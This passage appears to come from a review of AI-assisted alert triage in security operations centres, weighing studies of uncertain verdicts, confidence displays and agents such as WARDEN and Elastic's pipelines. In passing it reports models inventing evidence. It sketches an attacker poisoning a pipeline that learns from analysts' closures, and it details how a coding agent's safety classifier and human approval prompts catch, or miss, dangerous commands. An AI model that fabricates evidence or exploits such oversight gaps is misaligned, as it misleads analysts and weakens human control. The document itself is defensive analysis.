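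Practitioners seem to manage their distrust by choosing tasks where they can check the result. Among the Reddit posts describing active use, 28% were about scripts and queries and 26% about reports, compared with 18% for triage and incident response. This is sensible, since a failed script is usually easier to notice than an attack the tool has dismissed.

The posts also help explain the distrust. People complained that models gave wrong answers confidently and sometimes made up evidence to support them. A smaller group complained about having to check the models' output. One person, whose employer had replaced an older automation system with a language model, said the team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents. The users were anonymous, Nath and colleagues couldn't verify their jobs, and people with a grievance may be more likely to post.

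Google's security analysts were divided over AI drafts that they had to fact-check. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), 18 analysts worked with AI-written summaries of 50 past incidents. They cited factual problems in the AI version in 42% of comparisons with human-written summaries, and 59% of the AI drafts they edited needed at least one factual correction. Of the 13 who answered a closing survey, seven preferred to start from an AI draft, five preferred to write alone and one had no preference. Those who disliked the drafts often mentioned the mental effort of checking facts.

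The model's instructions were to stick to facts and avoid assumptions, but they gave it no way to mark a doubtful sentence. An analyst who knew that a draft might contain an error therefore had to check all of it. Accurate marks might have made checking easier, but the study didn't test this.

The same study shows that analysts' attitudes toward AI help are an incomplete guide to its results. Five of the 13 analysts thought their summaries were better with AI help, and five thought they were better without it. When two other analysts compared the edited AI drafts with the original human summaries, they preferred the edited drafts in 116 of 150 comparisons and the originals in 17.

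Thurner and colleagues asked practitioners which errors they would prefer a model to make. Most wanted it to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to a person. They feared over-reliance more than any other risk because it could let an attack through. One chief security officer said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

But a tool that leans towards false alarms doesn't admit uncertainty, because it gives doubtful cases the same label as clear attacks. One manager in the interviews described a model that kept flagging nightly backups as data theft, and a tool that leaned further towards false alarms would make more such mistakes. The ranking of fears also needs some caution, because over-reliance was one of five risks the interviewers raised with everyone. Still, a few practitioners admitted that they don't always check a model's output, so the fear has some basis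 in their behaviour.

### Uncertain drafts in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, a field study, provides the most direct evidence on how working analysts treat an uncertain verdict. It describes an AI agent called the Companion, which researchers developed while two of them worked as analysts in a university's SOC. The Companion searches the SOC's logs, looks up addresses in outside reputation services and drafts a report. An analyst then edits or replaces the draft and closes the ticket. From late April to the end of July 2026, six analysts used the Companion on 108 tickets. The researchers classified the verdict in each draft and each final report as benign, uncertain or malicious.

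| Verdict in the draft | Drafts | Analyst filed the same verdict | Analyst removed the recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 10 |

(The figures of 38 and 22 for matching verdicts follow from the paper's other totals.)

Analysts filed the same verdict as the draft on 72 tickets, or 67%. This rate understates how much they trusted the Companion, because 28 of the 36 mismatches were uncertain drafts that an analyst settled, 26 as benign and two as malicious. An uncertain verdict leaves the decision to the analyst, so settling the case isn't a rejection of the tool. When the draft gave a firm verdict, analysts kept it in 60 of 68 cases, or 88%.

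Analysts also kept most of the draft text. The researchers scored how much of each draft reached the final report, on a scale where a report written from scratch still scores about 50% because it describes the same incident. The median was 97.4% when the draft and the analyst gave the same verdict, and 96.4% when only one of them was uncertain. It fell to 67.9% on the seven tickets where the draft said "malicious" and the analyst decided "benign". Analysts therefore changed far less of the text when the Companion expressed doubt than when it gave a firm verdict they disagreed with.

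Analysts deleted the draft's stated uncertainty on 26 tickets and removed the recommended action from 24 of the 40 uncertain drafts. They usually had a reason. Of the 26 uncertain drafts they closed as benign, 15 concerned the same kind of alert, which fires when a device uses a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a computer on a private network reachable from outside. These tunnels look suspicious in isolation, but students at the university set them up all the time. The analysts knew this, but it wasn't in any system the Companion could search.

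Nobody independently checked whether the 26 closures were right. If one was wrong, the filed report may no longer contain the doubt that would have led a later investigator to reopen the case. The sample is also narrow. Three analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets, they chose which alerts to give the Companion, and the SOC's managers let only more experienced staff use it. The study mainly measures reliance, and its evidence on trust comes from conversations and field notes.

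### Confidence scores

A confidence score can show doubt without a separate "inconclusive" verdict. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested four ways of explaining an AI recommendation on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background. Each person labelled 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of explanation, as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives. The first kind showed only the AI's confidence, on a continuous scale. The second gave a reason in two or three sentences. The third described what would have changed the recommendation, such as the address not being on a list of known threats. The fourth showed a confidence bar with a written reason that people could open.

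| Explanation | Correct judgements | Seconds per alert | Trust score, out of 100 | Judgements changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 62.7 | 18% |
| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Confidence with optional reason | 82% | 19.1 | 77.9 | 23% |

(The published table has no column names, but the paper's text makes the order clear.)

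Confidence alone came last on both accuracy and trust. Participants called it helpful but insufficient, especially for ambiguous alerts, and 42% said they glanced at it but rarely looked at the details. Confidence scores can still help when combined with a reason. People who saw a confidence bar with a reason behind it were right 82% of the time, compared with 71% for people who saw a written reason. That is a gap of about 11 judgements, out of 96 for each kind of explanation. The layout also changed, so the confidence bar may not account for the whole gap.

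The trust scores are harder to interpret. Rajhans calls them "trust calibration", but they come from a questionnaire where a higher score means more trust. Measuring calibration would require comparing how people treated the AI's right and wrong recommendations, and the paper doesn't give the AI's error rate. The study also had no group without AI.

The paper advises designers to say explicitly when a model is unsure, which is reasonable, but the study didn't test this. It also claims that simple high-or-low labels made people accept or reject recommendations too early, although the prototype deliberately avoided such labels. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes the recommendations as preliminary because the sample was small.

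Explanations may lead people to trust output that doesn't deserve it. In the study, novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically. An engineer interviewed by Thurner and colleagues also said that a language model can be wrong and still give reasoning that looks sound. Explanations don't always help in practice, either. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites an earlier deployment in which analysts made limited use of an explainable-AI tool, and it didn't improve their accuracy.

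No published experiment appears to have given security analysts an explicit inconclusive verdict and measured how they responded. Bono's phishing trial had no third, inconclusive verdict. Chowdhury and Tanvir noted in January 2026 that researchers had barely studied how showing confidence and uncertainty changes triage decisions. Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment that would help. Junior and senior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure while the researchers varied what the model showed, including its confidence.

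### Alarms, advisers and language models

Research on alarms comes closer to a three-way verdict. A likelihood alarm has at least one level, such as "possible", between on and off. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988), people performed a tracking task while monitoring four numbers for signs of a problem. An automated monitor indicated how likely a problem was, through colours or synthetic speech. The graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the two tasks and didn't necessarily add to their mental load.

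Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) also gave people two tasks at once in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*. They compared likelihood alarms with ordinary ones, and some participants could check an alarm against the raw data. People with likelihood alarms reported more trust, followed alarms more often and did better on both tasks. When people with ordinary alarms could check the data, they did worse on the other task. This didn't happen with likelihood alarms, probably because people could check only the alarms that needed it.

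Sorting alerts by likelihood can raise trust even when detection doesn't improve. Suppose an ordinary alarm goes off 100 times and 20 of those are real problems. A graded version of the same detector might label 20 of those alerts "alarm", with 15 real problems among them, and the other 80 "possible", with five. A full alarm is now right 75% of the time instead of 20%, so people have good reason to trust it more. But they may ignore "possible" alerts, only 6% of which are real, and miss a quarter of the problems.

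A "possible" alarm suggests danger, so it resembles a "suspicious" verdict more than an inconclusive one. The tasks were also laboratory exercises, and problems were far more common in them than attacks are among SOC alerts.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine that was sometimes wrong. When the system hedged in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people were less confident in it and less likely to agree with it, and their own answers were more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that they followed fewer wrong answers, though still some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

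This matches the first row of the table at the start of this section, where people make better decisions when they rely less on a system that is often wrong. A vendor that measured only customer confidence would have removed the hedges and made its users less accurate.

People don't seem to dislike uncertainty itself. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice, predicted uncertain events, and then rated the advice or chose between advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a probability or a range, or said that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing, they were more likely to pick an adviser who gave this kind of uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice.

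*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) compared how confident language models were in their answers with how confident people were in those answers after reading the models' explanations. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the default explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. Rewriting the explanations to reflect the models' own confidence helped people judge accuracy better and tell right answers from wrong ones more reliably.

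Too much hedging can also do harm. Xu, Song and Lee (2025), in *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty*, had 156 people play a word-guessing game with help from a language model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to the most trust and satisfaction and the best performance in the game. The effects also differed with the model's accuracy. A word game has little in common with triage, but the result suggests that expressing more doubt isn't always better.

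All these experiments gave people some information, such as an answer, a likelihood or a clue. None tested a system that declined to answer. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi et al., 2022) tested real deferrals, but with people identifying animals in photographs. Apart from that study, there is little direct evidence of what happens when a system gives no answer.

### Why the results differ

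Much of the apparent conflict comes from wording. People may take "I'm not sure" as a sign that the adviser is incompetent, whereas "There is a 60% chance that this is malicious" describes the case and helps with the decision. This would explain why Gaertig and Simmons found a penalty for the first kind of statement but not the second. It also fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that first-person hedges, which express doubt about the system, had the stronger effect.

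A hedge also has to help users tell one case from another. Nath and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues (2025) in which general warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes had little effect. That is unsurprising, because a warning on every answer can't help anyone find the wrong ones. A system that gave an inconclusive verdict in nine cases out of ten would have almost the same problem.

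How often a system should abstain therefore depends on how well its abstentions match its errors, so no single rate is right for every tool. In the example with the 90% accurate tool, randomly placed marks reduced the number of correct decisions by six, while well-placed marks reduced it by two. If the tool could identify its ten errors exactly, it could mark only those ten. The analysts would then get 97 or 98 of the 100 alerts right, assuming they were still right 75% of the time on the marked alerts.

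People can learn how far to trust a system only if they find out when it was right, and in a SOC they seldom do. If one benign verdict in 1,000 is a missed attack, an analyst who learned the true answer to 20 closed cases a week would see such an error about once a year. She would have to base her trust on other things, such as how well the tool writes. The results from Steyvers and colleagues suggest that these are poor guides, since extra length alone made people more confident.

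The last difference is how much work the user has left when a system admits doubt. A reader can consider a hedged answer to a medical question in a moment, but an inconclusive verdict on an alert can take an analyst most of an hour if she has to start again. The Companion's uncertain drafts came with the log searches and look-ups already done. According to *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, collecting that context takes most of the time on a typical ticket, and the decision takes only a small part. The drafts therefore saved work even when they didn't reach a verdict.

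Analysts cared a great deal about being able to check that evidence. The Companion at first reported its look-ups as text, which was correct, but analysts were unwilling to accept it, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then made the Companion attach a screenshot of each source's own page, which the language model couldn't have made up. They noticed an immediate change in the analysts' attitude, and analysts reused at least some of the screenshots in 90% of later tickets. Only three tickets date from before the change, so the comparison is weak, but it is consistent with the complaints about checking from Google's analysts and from Reddit.

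### Do the remaining verdicts become more credible?

Supporters of abstention sometimes argue that people will believe a system's firm verdicts more readily if they have seen it admit doubt. The alarm experiments offer the best support, because people with graded alarms reported more trust and followed alarms more often. The field study is consistent with this, since analysts kept all 38 of the Companion's benign verdicts and 22 of its 30 malicious ones. But the study did not include a version of the Companion that always gave a firm verdict, so nobody knows whether analysts would have kept fewer verdicts from a system that never admitted doubt. They may also have agreed with the benign verdicts because most alerts are benign, or because they had seen the verdict first.

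Making verdicts more credible helps only if they are also more accurate. In the AURORA tests of malware detectors, some detectors were wrong more often in their most confident verdicts than on average. If such a detector also abstained, users could take this as a sign that its firm verdicts were reliable and check them less, even though that is where it made the most mistakes.

The same could happen with the payroll clerk's account. If the triage system abstains on strange logins from abroad, analysts may come to respect its caution. When it then confidently clears a thief using the clerk's own laptop, they may assume the investigation was thorough. This risk is hypothetical, but Bono's results for benign verdicts make it plausible. A SOC should therefore measure the accuracy of the firm verdicts before telling analysts to trust them more.

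The Companion was uncertain on 37% of its tickets, but its most frequent users still saved an estimated 30–50% of their time per ticket. That estimate may be generous, because it compares measured times with the analysts' own recollection of how long the work took by hand. The result is some evidence against critics' prediction that a system which abstains often will come to seem useless. The prediction must be true at some point, as it would be for an agent that abstained on every benign alert.

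The study would also have missed some analysts who found the Companion useless, because use was voluntary and anyone who gave up on it would have stopped adding tickets. The paper gives other reasons for the low counts of three of the six analysts: two left the SOC and one got access late. It says much less about the tickets that regular users chose not to give the Companion.

Analysts may also keep using a tool but stop taking its inconclusive verdicts seriously. The Companion was uncertain about the same harmless kind of tunnel alert at least 15 times, and analysts found only two of its 40 uncertain cases to be malicious. Someone who sees that pattern for months could start closing uncertain cases at a glance. Attackers use tunnels too, so one of those closures could eventually be a missed attack. A trust questionnaire might not reveal the habit, because the analyst could still like the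 tool and value its drafts. A drop in review times would be a better warning, especially if analysts began closing uncertain cases without opening the evidence.

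## What should an inconclusive verdict tell the analyst?

Suppose a triage system gives an inconclusive verdict on the payroll clerk's login at 02:50. If the verdict reads only "Inconclusive, confidence 48%, needs human review", the analyst has to repeat every search, including the ones that worked. The table shows a more useful verdict and matches each entry to one of the four reasons for abstaining.

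| Entry | Useful version of the same verdict | Reason for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| What the system checked | The address belongs to a commercial VPN with thousands of users. The session opened three emails. The mail log is complete to 02:50 and shows no new forwarding rule. | The evidence conflicts |
| What it could not check | The record of the second login step on her phone has not arrived. | Evidence is missing |
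| What would change the answer | An approval on her phone would make the login probably benign. A refusal would make it probably malicious. | The case is unlike earlier ones |
| Next step | Look for the phone record at 02:55. If it is still missing, ring the clerk on the number in the staff directory. Only the payroll manager can approve locking her account today. | The system lacks authority |

The third entry matters most in unfamiliar cases, where the system has no similar past logins for comparison and has to name a fact that would settle the case. The note that the mail log is complete shows the analyst that the search for a forwarding rule worked and found nothing.

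Zane's master's thesis at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, *WARDEN* (2026), describes a real case handled by the triage agent of the same name, which he built for his company's SOC. An administrator's account removed 13 accounts from the most privileged group on a customer's network within about two seconds. Nearly all of them were filed under deactivated users, so the removals looked like cleanup. But WARDEN couldn't find the login record that would show which computer the administrator had used, so it couldn't rule out a stolen password. It returned "needs human review", named the missing record and listed retrieving it as the first recommended action.

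Naming the missing record also lets a reader check whether the agent searched for the right one. The thesis names Windows event 4626, but Windows logs an ordinary successful login, with its source address, as event 4624. Unless the number is an error in the write-up, the agent looked for the wrong record. A second agent reviewed the verdict and agreed that 4626 was the only important gap. The published list of removed accounts also includes the administrator's own account, among the deactivated users. If that isn't an anonymisation error, it was the most suspicious fact in the case.

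More detail in a verdict doesn't always help the analyst. Only three of the verdict's seven recommended actions would help an analyst decide the case. The other four were general improvements, such as changing how the customer handles departing staff, and Zane accepts that such findings belong in a security audit.

### Should the verdict show which way the system leans?

A system that abstains usually still has a tentative answer. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested whether reviewers should see it. The task was to say whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI system decided about 99% of the images and deferred the rest. In the full test collection, it was right on 97.8% of the images it decided, and its tentative labels were right on 57.7% of those it deferred.

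The researchers showed 198 people recruited online 80 images on which the AI had deferred. They chose the images so that the AI's tentative label was right on exactly half. Each person judged 20 images in each of four conditions: with no message, with a notice that the AI had deferred, with its tentative label, and with both. The table shows how often people were right. The figures in the second row are estimates from the paper's averages.

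| | No notice of deferral | Notice of deferral |
|---|---|---|
| No tentative label | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Tentative label shown | About 57% | About 59% |

People did best when they were told that the AI had deferred but weren't shown its label. On average, the notice raised accuracy by 3.0 points and the label lowered it by 2.4, and both effects were statistically significant. Bondi and colleagues think the notice made people concentrate harder, but they didn't record how long people took.

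Wrong labels lowered accuracy more than right labels raised it. Without the notice, a wrong label cut accuracy from 50.6% to 41.9%, while a right one raised it by 5.1 points. The researchers attribute this to people and the AI struggling with the same images. Most people already agreed with the AI when it was right, so the label could help little. When it was wrong, more people were undecided or right, and the label could mislead them. People also followed the label more when they were less confident in their own answer. When the notice accompanied a wrong label, accuracy stayed at about 50%, so the notice seems to have offered some protection.

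Assuming the effects of right and wrong labels stayed the same, showing a label without the notice would help only if the AI were right on more than about 63% of deferred cases. The AI was right on nine of the ten practice images, which may have made its labels too persuasive. An analyst could make a similar mistake by assuming that a system's tentative labels are as accurate as its firm verdicts.

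The wildlife study differs from security work in several ways. Its participants had no evidence beyond the photograph, whereas an analyst can search for more or call the clerk. They were also not specialists. Two experts who took the same test did better with the notice too, but the label affected them somewhat differently, and Bondi and colleagues don't expect the exact pattern to hold for other data or levels of expertise. The notice appeared on only half the images, so it stood out. In a queue of deferred alerts, every case would have one, and analysts might soon stop noticing it.

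The influence of a tentative label on unsure people is more likely to carry over to security analysts, because many of the cases a system defers are hard for them too. It also fits Bono's finding that analysts missed more phishing emails when they saw a wrong benign verdict. A cautious SOC could use the tentative label to order the queue but hide it until the analyst has recorded a first view. If the label is usually right, hiding it withholds useful information from the analyst, and no published study appears to have tested this approach on security alerts.

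### What should happen while the case waits?

Somebody also has to decide what the system does until a person reviews the case. The system can allow the activity, block it, quarantine the item so that someone can release it intact later, or limit what the item can do.

The right default depends on what is awaiting review. Suppose an email attachment has a 5% chance of being malicious, a production server has a 5% chance of being compromised, and reviewing either takes an hour. In that hour, a malicious attachment would do 400 units of damage and a compromised server 300. The table compares the defaults using invented figures, with the harm to legitimate activity in brackets.

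| Default | Email attachment | Expected cost | Production server | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Deliver it (0) | 20 | Leave it running (0) | 15 |
| Block | Reject it, so the sender must try again (10) | 9.5 | Shut it down (200) | 190 |
| Quarantine | Hold it for an hour (1) | 1.0 | Cut it off from the network (200) | 190 |
| Limit | Show an image of its pages (0.5), which prevents 90% of the damage | 2.5 | Stop new outgoing connections and administrator logins (5), which prevents 80% of the damage | 7.8 |

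Quarantine is best for the attachment because an hour's delay does little harm. An image of its pages would stop malicious code but could still show a false invoice. For the server, quarantine is as disruptive as a shutdown because customers lose the service either way. Limiting the server is the best default when the chance of compromise is between about 2% and 76%. Shutting it down could also erase evidence in its memory.

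Every default needs a time limit and a rule for what follows. If quarantine releases attachments automatically after an hour, an attacker only has to wait, but if it never releases them, the company loses real invoices. The verdict should therefore state which restriction is in force and when it ends.

WARDEN doesn't restrict activity itself, so the activity continues unless other software has already stopped it. The agent often can't tell whether that has happened. It returned "needs human review" on 15 of 20 alerts from Microsoft's Defender antivirus software. Zane explains that such an alert doesn't always show whether the malicious file ran or whether Defender quarantined it.

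### Elastic's alert pipeline

Elastic, which sells search and security software, uses its own products in its SOC. Each alert first goes through fixed database queries, up to 16 for alerts from cloud and login services. If a query finds an innocent explanation, the workflow closes the alert without using AI.

These rules never abstain, so a loose one can close an alert about a real attack. The published example closes an alert if the same internet address had a low-risk login in the past 24 hours, but it doesn't check whose login it was. A colleague's ordinary login through the same VPN could therefore close the alert about the payroll clerk.

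An AI agent assesses the remaining alerts. It must label each one "true positive" or "false positive", and it also gives an assessment, which can be "unknown", and a confidence of high or low. The workflow closes high-confidence false positives and opens a case for everything else. Specialised agents investigate each case, then a final-review agent writes a verdict in it for an analyst. Doubtful alerts therefore reach a person if the first agent reports low confidence. However, the closing rule as described ignores the assessment, so the workflow would close a high-confidence "false positive" even if its assessment was "unknown".

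Elastic reports that the pipeline cut investigation time from 30 minutes to under three, but gives no error rate for the alerts it closes. The customer version, described in Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero*, has a third class, "inconclusive". Automatic closing is off by default and applies only to alerts classified as false positives above a chosen confidence, so inconclusive alerts stay open.

In another account of its SOC, Elastic explains how analysts' corrections get back to the agents. At first, AI verdicts matched the analysts' decisions about 60% of the time. The analysts stopped reading the AI summaries because reading a wrong one took longer than doing the triage. Agreement rose to 92% after the team gave the agents the instructions written for each detection rule, details of the user's job, and records of cases from the same rule in the previous 30 days. These records include the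 analysts' reasons for closing each case and any notes on what the AI got wrong.

That figure measures agreement, not accuracy, and the analysts and the agents can influence each other. Automation bias could raise agreement if analysts see the AI's verdict before they choose a reason for closing the case. The agents are then instructed to treat that reason as the truth, so a case wrongly closed as benign becomes a precedent for later ones. Elastic has since let analysts accept the AI's verdict and close the case with one click, which could strengthen the effect.

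The agents' report template has several useful entries, including what a malicious version of the activity would look like and whom to ask for confirmation, but no separate entry for failed searches. The instructions also forbid hedging in the short summary at the top, so an analyst in a hurry could tell that the agent was unsure only from a confidence percentage.

### Elastic's bug reports

Elastic also uses AI to triage reports from outside researchers who say they have found security flaws in its products. According to *Agents vs. agents* (Kakavas, 2026), triaging a typical report this way costs about $2, while an engineer would need 30 to 60 minutes. The first agent can recommend rejecting a report, accepting it as theoretical, trying to reproduce the flaw, or asking the researcher for more information. The last option suits cases where evidence is missing, because the researcher can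 often supply it.

A second agent forms its own view of the report before reading the first agent's analysis. It then agrees, adjusts the details or disagrees. If it disagrees, the system stops and shows an engineer both the original analysis and the objections. An engineer makes the final decision on every report.

The system's verdicts matched the engineers' on 85% of 764 reports with known outcomes. It rejects roughly 70% of reports at the analysis stage. If engineers reject a similar share, a program that rejected everything would match them about 70% of the time, so 85% is a more modest result than it sounds. Kakavas says the team tuned the rules on its entire history of more than 3,300 reports. If the 764 were among them, the system may do worse on new reports. The article doesn't give the share of real flaws that the system would have rejected, or how often the second agent disagrees.

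Unlike the alert pipeline, the bug-report system doesn't learn from outcomes yet. Kakavas sees this as protection against people who submit reports designed to shift the agent's judgement over time. The alert pipeline may be open to a similar attack. An intruder could trigger the same rule with harmless activity until analysts had closed a dozen cases as benign, then use the same pattern for a real attack.

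### WARDEN's 60 alerts

WARDEN closes some alerts with fixed rules for known false positives and investigates the rest. An investigation starts with a score of about 50, which rises with evidence of an attack and falls with evidence of harmless activity. Scores below 30 mean "false positive", scores above 70 mean "true positive", and alerts with scores in between go to a person. If the agent finds no evidence either way, the score therefore stays near 50 and the agent abstains, which is safer than dismissing an alert after empty searches. But the score can fall because an event was isolated, so a failed search for related events might still push it towards "false positive".

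In a trial on 60 real alerts, WARDEN returned 32 inconclusive verdicts, 20 false positives and eight true positives. Fixed rules closed nine of the false positives, and the agent investigated the other 51 alerts and abstained on 63% of them. Zane treats this as a valid outcome of a cautious design. That is reasonable for a trial of this size, but a SOC with thousands of alerts a day couldn't review nearly two-thirds of them.

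Analysts rated 54 of the 60 results as fully satisfactory, which suggests they don't mind frequent abstention if the investigation is useful. The evidence is limited because analysts chose which alerts to submit and rated the results after seeing them. The thesis also describes these alerts as ambiguous in one place and simple in another. It doesn't report how the 32 inconclusive cases ended or how much time the agent saved on them.

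### Coding agents that ask permission

Coding agents write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask for permission first, which is a form of deferral caused by a lack of authority.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

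An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's auto mode uses this classifier in place of most approval requests. The classifier is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment, and to allow the rest. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

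Anthropic has an interest in these results because it was arguing for the new default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The published comparison also omits how many safe commands the classifier blocked. Still, testers missed most of the commands even though they knew someone was evaluating them.

Users reject 39% of the whole plans an agent presents, a much higher rate than for single commands. They may read plans more carefully because plans are less frequent and easier to understand. But they also reject plans for reasons of taste, so the difference doesn't measure attention alone.

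Analysts in a SOC could develop the same habit if they can clear cases with one click, especially if nearly all the cases are benign. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Such checks would probably work better if requests were rare and each one explained what the command would change and whether anyone could undo it, but the experiment with the 1,053 testers didn't compare different kinds of request.
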